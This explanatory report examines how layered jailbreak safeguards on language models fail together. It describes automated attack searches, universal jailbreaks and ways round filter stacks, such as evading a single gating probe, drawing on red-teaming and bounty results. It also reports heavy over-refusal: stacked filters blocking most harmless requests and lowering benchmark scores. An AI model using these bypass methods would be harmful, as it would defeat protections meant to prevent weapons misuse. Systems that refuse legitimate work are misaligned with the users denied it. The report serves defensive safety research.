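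The remedy depends on why the filters fail together. If they do so because they work in similar ways, a designer can replace one with a different kind. If they do so because Vicuna readily answers certain requests, a different weak filter probably won't help, and the designer needs a safeguard that is strong on those requests or a model that refuses them more reliably.

The 71% figure also depends on the test conditions. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the correlation under the rewriting attack, and for 34% on Llama-2 under the genetic search.

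### The same prompts through every safeguard

The comparisons so far used a different prompt for each safeguard, but in a real stack one prompt has to pass every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model, and ran all 800 through every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts. The token filter blocked 7 and the middle-layer probe 30. When one of these four did not block a prompt, it returned exactly the answer Vicuna would have given without it. The guard model blocked 786. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote blocked no prompts outright, but they nearly always changed the answer.

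The failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, and also with the failures of the model with no safeguard at all. When filters rarely act, the correlation between their failures mostly reflects that inactivity rather than shared weaknesses. The researchers recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison to expose filters that do nothing.

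Measurements of transfer have the same problem. With the guard excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were designed for and 69.5% of the time against the others. An attacker has little to adapt to when a safeguard doesn't change the system, so these similar rates are weak evidence that attacks transfer between safeguards. The density detector in the 2017 image experiments was similarly misleading.

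The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its failures still correlated at 0.965 with the unprotected model's. It mostly blocked prompts that Llama-2 would have refused anyway. The token filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked on the unprotected model, so its correlation was lower, at 0.520.

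These results come from a single run of the experiment, so there is no measure of how much they would vary.

### Attacks on the assembled stack

The seven safeguards run in a fixed order, and any one of them can stop a request. The researchers attacked the whole stack with the genetic search, then used it on four pairs of safeguards and on the six-layer stack without the guard. For each combination, they also calculated a composed estimate from the separate tests, which is the share of requests for which the attack had beaten every safeguard in the combination when that safeguard was tested alone.

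| Stack on Vicuna | Attack on the whole stack | Composed estimate | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token filter and perturbation vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

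None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack cut the attack success rate by about 7 points compared with its best member, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The expected reduction, based on the separate tests, was 17 points.

In all five rows without the guard, the composed estimate was too optimistic by 7 to 10 points. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the members, but for the pairs, randomness in the attack search may explain most of the error. If a stack had two safeguards that did nothing, an attack on it would succeed 74% of the time, just as it does on the bare model. The composed estimate would be only about 67%, because the search is partly random and two separate runs would both succeed on only that share of requests. That 7-point error is about as large as the errors for the four real pairs. With six members, all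 six separate searches have to succeed on the same request, which makes the estimate even more optimistic.

In an earlier version of the study, the composed estimate erred in the other direction. It was 19% for the six layers, but the attack on the assembled stack never succeeded because the search found no prompt that passed all six at once. The researchers had set the filters' thresholds on the same harmless prompts they used to measure false refusals, and the token filter let through only 35% of attacks. In the current version, the thresholds come from a separate collection of ordinary instructions, and the same filter lets through 74%. The current search also starts from prompts that already work against the bare model, so it is less likely to get stuck. The earlier 0% therefore probably resulted more from the thresholds and the search than from the value of six layers.

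With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and with so few successful attacks the test could hardly have shown an improvement. The 2.3% also comes from testing against the genetic search, which the guard usually blocks. It gives little reason to expect the same protection against attacks like the rewriting attack, which got past the guard 19% of the time.

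### What the stack cost in refusals

The benchmark pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. Vicuna alone refused 8% of the harmless requests. With a single safeguard added, it refused between 8% and 39%, depending on the safeguard, and the guard model's rate was 26%. If the stack had refused exactly the requests that at least one safeguard refused alone, it would have refused 60%. It actually refused 83%.

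The stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model answers, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone. The composed estimate therefore underestimated how often the stack would refuse harmless requests, as well as how often attacks would succeed.

The seven safeguards shared many of their false alarms when tested separately. If their refusals had been independent, 81% of the harmless requests would have been refused by at least one safeguard, but the actual figure was 60%. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this overlap is good for users, but interactions in the assembled stack more than cancelled the benefit.

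Adding six layers to the guard model gave no measurable extra protection against the genetic search, but it raised the share of matched harmless requests refused from 26% to 83%. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal. Both sets contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which are more likely to set off a filter than ordinary traffic. The researchers had set the thresholds to block about 1% of general instructions, yet the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. A developer who calibrates filters on everyday text can therefore badly underestimate how often they will refuse sensitive but legitimate questions. McKenzie and colleagues considered even a 15% refusal rate too high for most products.

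### Old models, one annotator and strong defenses

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 date from 2023 and are far weaker than current commercial models. All the attacks used single messages, and the safeguards were mostly simple ones. Six of them did little against the genetic search, but that is not evidence of how well filters that a large company trains on its own data would work.

In the repeat on Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded against the unprotected model on only about 15% of requests. With so few successes, the three estimates of the no-safeguard control (0.504, 0.237 and 0.171) were too scattered to serve as a baseline. After two runs the control stood at 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the third run removed that confirmation. The full stack blocked all 300 attempts but also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Measurements of this kind work only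 when the safeguards fail fairly often, so they are least informative about the strong safeguards that developers most want to combine.

One comparison did hold up. Without the guard, the six-layer stack on Llama-2 let through 6.3% of attempts. The composed estimate was 1.3%, and the best single layer let through 5.3%.

Whether a safeguard helps can also depend on the model it protects. On identical prompts, the perturbation vote lowered attack success on Vicuna but not on Llama-2. *NRT-Bench* found that an extra defense layer helped one model and hurt another, and it suggests a possible reason for that result. The guardrails classify structured messages such as action requests but not ordinary prose, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may have expressed more of its harmful turns in prose.

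Grading is another source of error. A language model decided whether each attack had succeeded, and it gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls with the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore took the majority of five verdicts. One of them labeled 618 responses by hand, without seeing the grader's verdict or which safeguard was in place. Most of these were responses on which the grader had been inconsistent or had declined to answer. This person counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels, so the published success rates may be somewhat low. With the human labels, the control fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it. The main finding still holds, but it depends on how one person, who was not independent of the study, judged the hard cases.

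The rewriting attack provides a better check, with a lower control value of 0.296. Again, no pair exceeded the control by more than 0.030. Two quite different searches thus gave the same result for the pairs, although a different safeguard was strongest under each search.

### Correlated errors in other judges and filters

Other researchers have measured similar overlaps on newer models, mostly without an attacker. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied the checks that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action, such as a database command, may run. The checks were one layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language-model judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Yang tested them on 1,119 actions, 560 of them labeled as ones to block.

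The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence predicts that 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2% did.

Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent layers. If $P$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, then

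$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

For the two judges, $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$ is about 1.3, so the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The rules and the judge together are equivalent to about 2.1. Across all pairs, counting a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge to 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65. Using judges from different companies barely helped, as a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as the Claude models did with one another.

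This is more encouraging than the Vicuna results because one pair does nearly as well as independence would predict. But that depends on the rules being good at their task. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection of cloud and infrastructure commands they weren't written for. A new set of cloud rules lowered the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. On a set of risky code written by another team, the failures of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

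Yang also did not test an adaptive attacker, so the finding that rules and judges fail nearly independently applies only to ordinary dangerous actions. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

Panels of judges overlap outside safety too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

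$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With nine judges this gives 2.18. Adding more judges can't raise the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the overlap, which seems to contradict the 71% from Vicuna, but the two studies measure difficulty differently. When Kohli shuffled the errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty alone could account for only a small part of the original correlation. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used how often the same attack beat the same model without a safeguard. A measure taken from the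 system under test will naturally explain more of that system's failures. In Yang's data, the share of the overlap due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and how the test counted referrals to a human. Together, these studies give good evidence that failures overlap, but the share due to difficulty varies with how it is measured.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models all got the same question wrong. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, estimates of this rate based on pairwise correlation were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. When the same science questions came with multiple-choice answers, the models almost never all failed. Picking the best model for each question cannot produce a right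 answer when every model is wrong, just as no choice among safeguards can stop a prompt that all of them miss.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters against jailbreaks, provides the most hopeful evidence for combining learned safeguards. It compared a probe with separate classifier models that read the text. The scores of the probe and a small classifier were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone, while combining two classifiers gave a modest gain.

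The probes on Vicuna, by contrast, blocked none of the attacked prompts, although the middle-layer probe had caught 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording. The attacker's access may explain part of the difference. In the Vicuna experiments, the search could check each candidate against the probe before choosing a final prompt, which an outside user of a commercial service normally cannot do. A probe that uses different signals than a text classifier does can therefore add protection, but how much depends on what the attacker can learn about the probe's scores.

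## What red-teaming of deployed layered safeguards shows

The developer of a commercial model can use better filters than those tested with Vicuna, close suspicious accounts, and repair its defenses after an attack. Evidence about such systems comes mainly from red-teaming, in which a company or government asks people to break a system and records what they achieve. Red-teamers attack all the layers together, so their results do not depend on estimates that combine separate results for each layer. But the developer usually runs the test, and it lasts a limited time.

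### The layers around a commercial model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has most of the layers of safeguards that developers now use. The model is trained to refuse some requests. When classifiers detect a restricted topic, such as cyberattacks, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Access checks limit Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organizations, and everyone else gets Fable 5.

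Fable users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic can use the stored conversations to look for patterns across many requests from one account. It can retrain a classifier to block a reported bypass, as it did within weeks of the release.

OpenAI filters conversations in two tiers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on a dangerous field such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only those that do.

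### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that, for example, allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example questions and answers for each rule, and the team trains two classifiers on them. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as it is generated and can cut it off partway.

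Sharma's group was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Someone without expertise who wants to build a weapon needs many answers and can't check whether they are right. In a simplified calculation, the group assumed that such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes the independence because the same technique works at all ten steps.

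Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug-bounty program, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but that figure is based partly on their own reports and may be too high.

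None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. At the full-detail standard, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned how to score well with the automated grader.

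Researchers traced one red-teaming report, which had looked like a complete success, to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged a response. Testing only the classifiers would have missed this error.

The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more compute. In an automated test, it let through fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers. The red-teamers did not attack either of these other versions, so their thousands of hours of work tested only the system that refused 44% of traffic.

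### What further attacks found

Anthropic's later testing found universal jailbreaks in a deployable version with an input and an output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares that system with three successors. Red-teamers now had eight forbidden questions, and a bypass counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of them in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

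| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight | Share of production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two such classifiers, the second used only when the first is suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty program | 0.036% | 27.8% |
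| A probe, followed by a classifier when the probe is suspicious | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The number of bypasses per query falls from the top row to the bottom, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, red-teamers would have found about four high-risk bypasses in the 226,000 queries they sent to the second system and about four in the 198,000 they sent to the last. They found two and one, but the difference could be luck. Across the three newer systems, they found eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. Some improvement is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. The models behind the filters also differed, and the test of the two-stage system used different questions and rewards.

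The time red-teamers needed did not rise steadily either. The four universal jailbreaks against the first system took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own account, and the one universal jailbreak against the second took 100 hours. High-risk bypasses of the third system took 33 hours on average, and the single high-risk bypass of the last took 30.

According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The "none" in that row therefore reflects only what one group of people achieved under one set of incentives. The last row is limited in a similar way, since it rests on about 1,736 hours of work, or roughly ten months of full-time work for one person.

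The improvements in refusal rate and computing are clearer, because production traffic gives far more data than a few rare bypasses do. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the fairer comparison is with the 0.073% in their own table. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the single classifier needed. If the first system still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the final one adds less than 1%.

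### Whether more layers or a stronger layer made the difference

Sharma's group measured what each layer contributed by replaying a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against partial versions of the 2025 system:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | 16% |
| Model with refusal training | 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

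Refusal training stopped only one in eight attacks. The input classifier stopped about six of every seven that got past it, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. The output classifier was worth having, but most of the protection came from adding a strong input classifier to weak refusal training.

The red-teamers had written these prompts against the complete system. To avoid the classifiers, they had often changed their questions so much that even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The stack made attacks less useful as well as less likely to get through. An attacker who faced only the input classifier could have concentrated on it, so 2% is probably too low for that configuration, and the replay may understate how much the output classifier adds.

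The successor offers a more direct test, because Anthropic replaced two filters with one. One of the old filters read only the prompt and the other only the answer, but some exchanges are recognizably harmful only when the two are read together. The single classifier that read both had about half as many high-risk bypasses per query and refused about half as much production traffic. However, it was also a larger model than the output filter it replaced and 50% more expensive to run.

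McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, had kept the prompt hidden from their output filter. Separating the filters this way makes their mistakes less alike but gives each one less information. In Anthropic's tests the extra information seems to have mattered more, although a difference of two bypasses against thirteen is suggestive at best. Anthropic did not test the single classifier with an additional output filter, which would have shown whether a second layer still helped.

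In the last system, combining serves mainly to save money. The probe costs almost nothing, because it reads activations that the model has already computed. It watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The final score $z$ is a weighted average of the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system escalates about 110 exchanges for each one it refuses, so the probe can flag far more exchanges than a filter that blocks them itself. This avoids the false alarms that accumulate when every layer can block. But the classifier never checks conversations that the probe doesn't flag, so attacking the system is no harder than evading the probe, which has a low threshold for flagging.

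The probe also adds some strength, since it and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. But Cunningham's group measured that benefit in a static test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and chose the weights for each pair on the same data it used for scoring.

A strong outer layer can also hide changes in an inner one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, the model helped with security work that could be either legitimate or harmful more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic nevertheless judged its complete cyber safeguards about as robust as those of Claude Fable 5.1. If that is right, the filters are stopping misuse that refusal training prevented in other models, and a failure of the filters would allow more misuse than before.

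### Tests by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several companies and found universal jailbreaks in every system, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But its experts needed much longer to find one for some models and some kinds of harmful request. The time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

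This is the best evidence of improved safeguards from testers who did not build them. It supports the developers' view that determined people now have to work much harder. It is also consistent with the 2017 result on images, since a few hours is not much for an expert with a serious purpose. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak does that work only once, and can then write the jailbreak down and share it.

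The 40-fold figure combines the effects of additional filters, better training and stricter thresholds, so it does not show whether layering caused the improvement. Protection also varied between companies. In joint tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks.

### Claude Fable 5 before and after release

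Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards in two ways before release, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns for each task and could go back and retry whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The two models differ in more than their filters, so the gap doesn't measure what the filters alone contributed. Anthropic also said that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex tasks. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two task-specific jailbreaks but no universal one.

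Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and disputed the government's reasoning. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. A thousand hours of testing had suggested that the safeguards were strong, but did not settle whether one narrow gap was acceptable, which depends on how much harm the gap allows and on who decides.

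Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Much like a static test, this figure covers one known technique after a repair. The protection also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

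Safeguards also hinder ordinary users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Mowshowitz found the range of biology questions that went to the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but also a deliberately wide safety margin that would continue to block some benign uses. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by a developer who blogs as paddo, compares the two versions of Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, the safeguards lowered the public version's score by 5.1 points, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

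### Layers that do not judge the text

Some requests are legitimate or dangerous depending on who sends them and with what authorization, as Anthropic notes in its account of the Fable safeguards. A security tester hired to break into a company's network may send exactly the same request as a criminal, and no text classifier can tell identical texts apart. If 95 professionals and 5 criminals send the same request, a filter can block all 100 or none, and adding a second or third text filter doesn't change that. An identity check can in principle let only the 95 through.

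This is why Anthropic offers the same model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version through verification programs. Getting past vetting takes a false identity, a stolen account or an accomplice, and rewording a prompt doesn't help. The effort needed to evade the filters and the effort needed to evade the vetting are therefore more likely to add up, as they do when detectors use separate features. But vetting replaces some of the filters instead of adding to them, so a criminal who gets through it faces weaker safeguards than the public does.

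Limits on attempts work differently, by making a bypass harder to find. Red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to Anthropic's probe-based system for each high-risk bypass they found. If a service closed each account after 1,000 such queries, the same search would use up about 200 accounts. As far as the published reports show, participants in the bounty programs faced no such limit. Sharma's group even counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. In this respect the tests probably understate how hard the complete stack is to beat. But limits on attempts don't help against someone who practices on a substitute system, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their staged-attack study.

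Monitoring over time can also use evidence that a single exchange does not contain. If a filter blocks 0.05% of a typical user's requests and 90% of an attacker's, the attacker will almost certainly have at least three blocks in the first ten requests. For a typical user, the chance is about one in 67 million if each block is independent of the others. But blocks are not independent for everyone. A chemist whose daily work resembles a forbidden topic may trigger the filter repeatedly, and Sharma's group found that chemistry questions set off its classifiers more often. An account-level rule would then flag some of the people who most need the model, unless someone reviews the cases or verifies the users' identities.

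Sending blocked requests to a weaker model limits the damage when an attack succeeds. paddo reports that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the classifiers kept passing the work to the older model. The protection depends on how much less capable the fallback model is, so it weakens if that model can itself do harm.

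Quick repairs shorten the time a bypass works. If nobody notices the bypass, an expert who spent 30 hours finding it can use it for months. If the company finds and blocks it within two days, the attacker has to spend a similar effort for every two days of access. Quick repairs therefore help most against people who need many answers over a long period, and least against someone who needs only one.

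### What the tests leave out

The results of all these tests depend on who took part and what they could gain. Anthropic paid about $95,000 in the 2025 program and rewarded answers once they reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. But they also told participants which answers had met the standard, which a real attacker without expertise would not know.

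People who find a bypass and intend to use it don't report it, so public counts leave out the cases that matter most. Companies also publish selectively. Sharma's group omitted some details of its system for security reasons, which is sensible but makes the results harder to check. The two system cards of September 2026 state that Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but this is one category on a severity scale, so the statement doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

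Nearly all the detailed numbers come from Anthropic, whose staff designed the safeguards, chose the forbidden questions, built the graders and defined what counted as a universal jailbreak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that in its safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlighted this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and argued that a report's length does not show how complete it is.

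So far, outside reviewers have often examined only documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula, a Norwegian research center, compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of other cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees.

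### The pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

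Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That restriction concerned different safeguards, because filters against outside misuse do little about a model that takes harmful actions on its own.

The pause is informative because Anthropic had other options. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it had accepted more false alarms in return for a wider safety margin. It could also have restricted the new models to vetted users, as it does with Mythos. If Anthropic had expected another filter of similar quality to close the gap, it would have had a strong commercial reason to add one and release the models. Instead, Amodei's stated condition for resuming general release is that the existing kind of filter improves.
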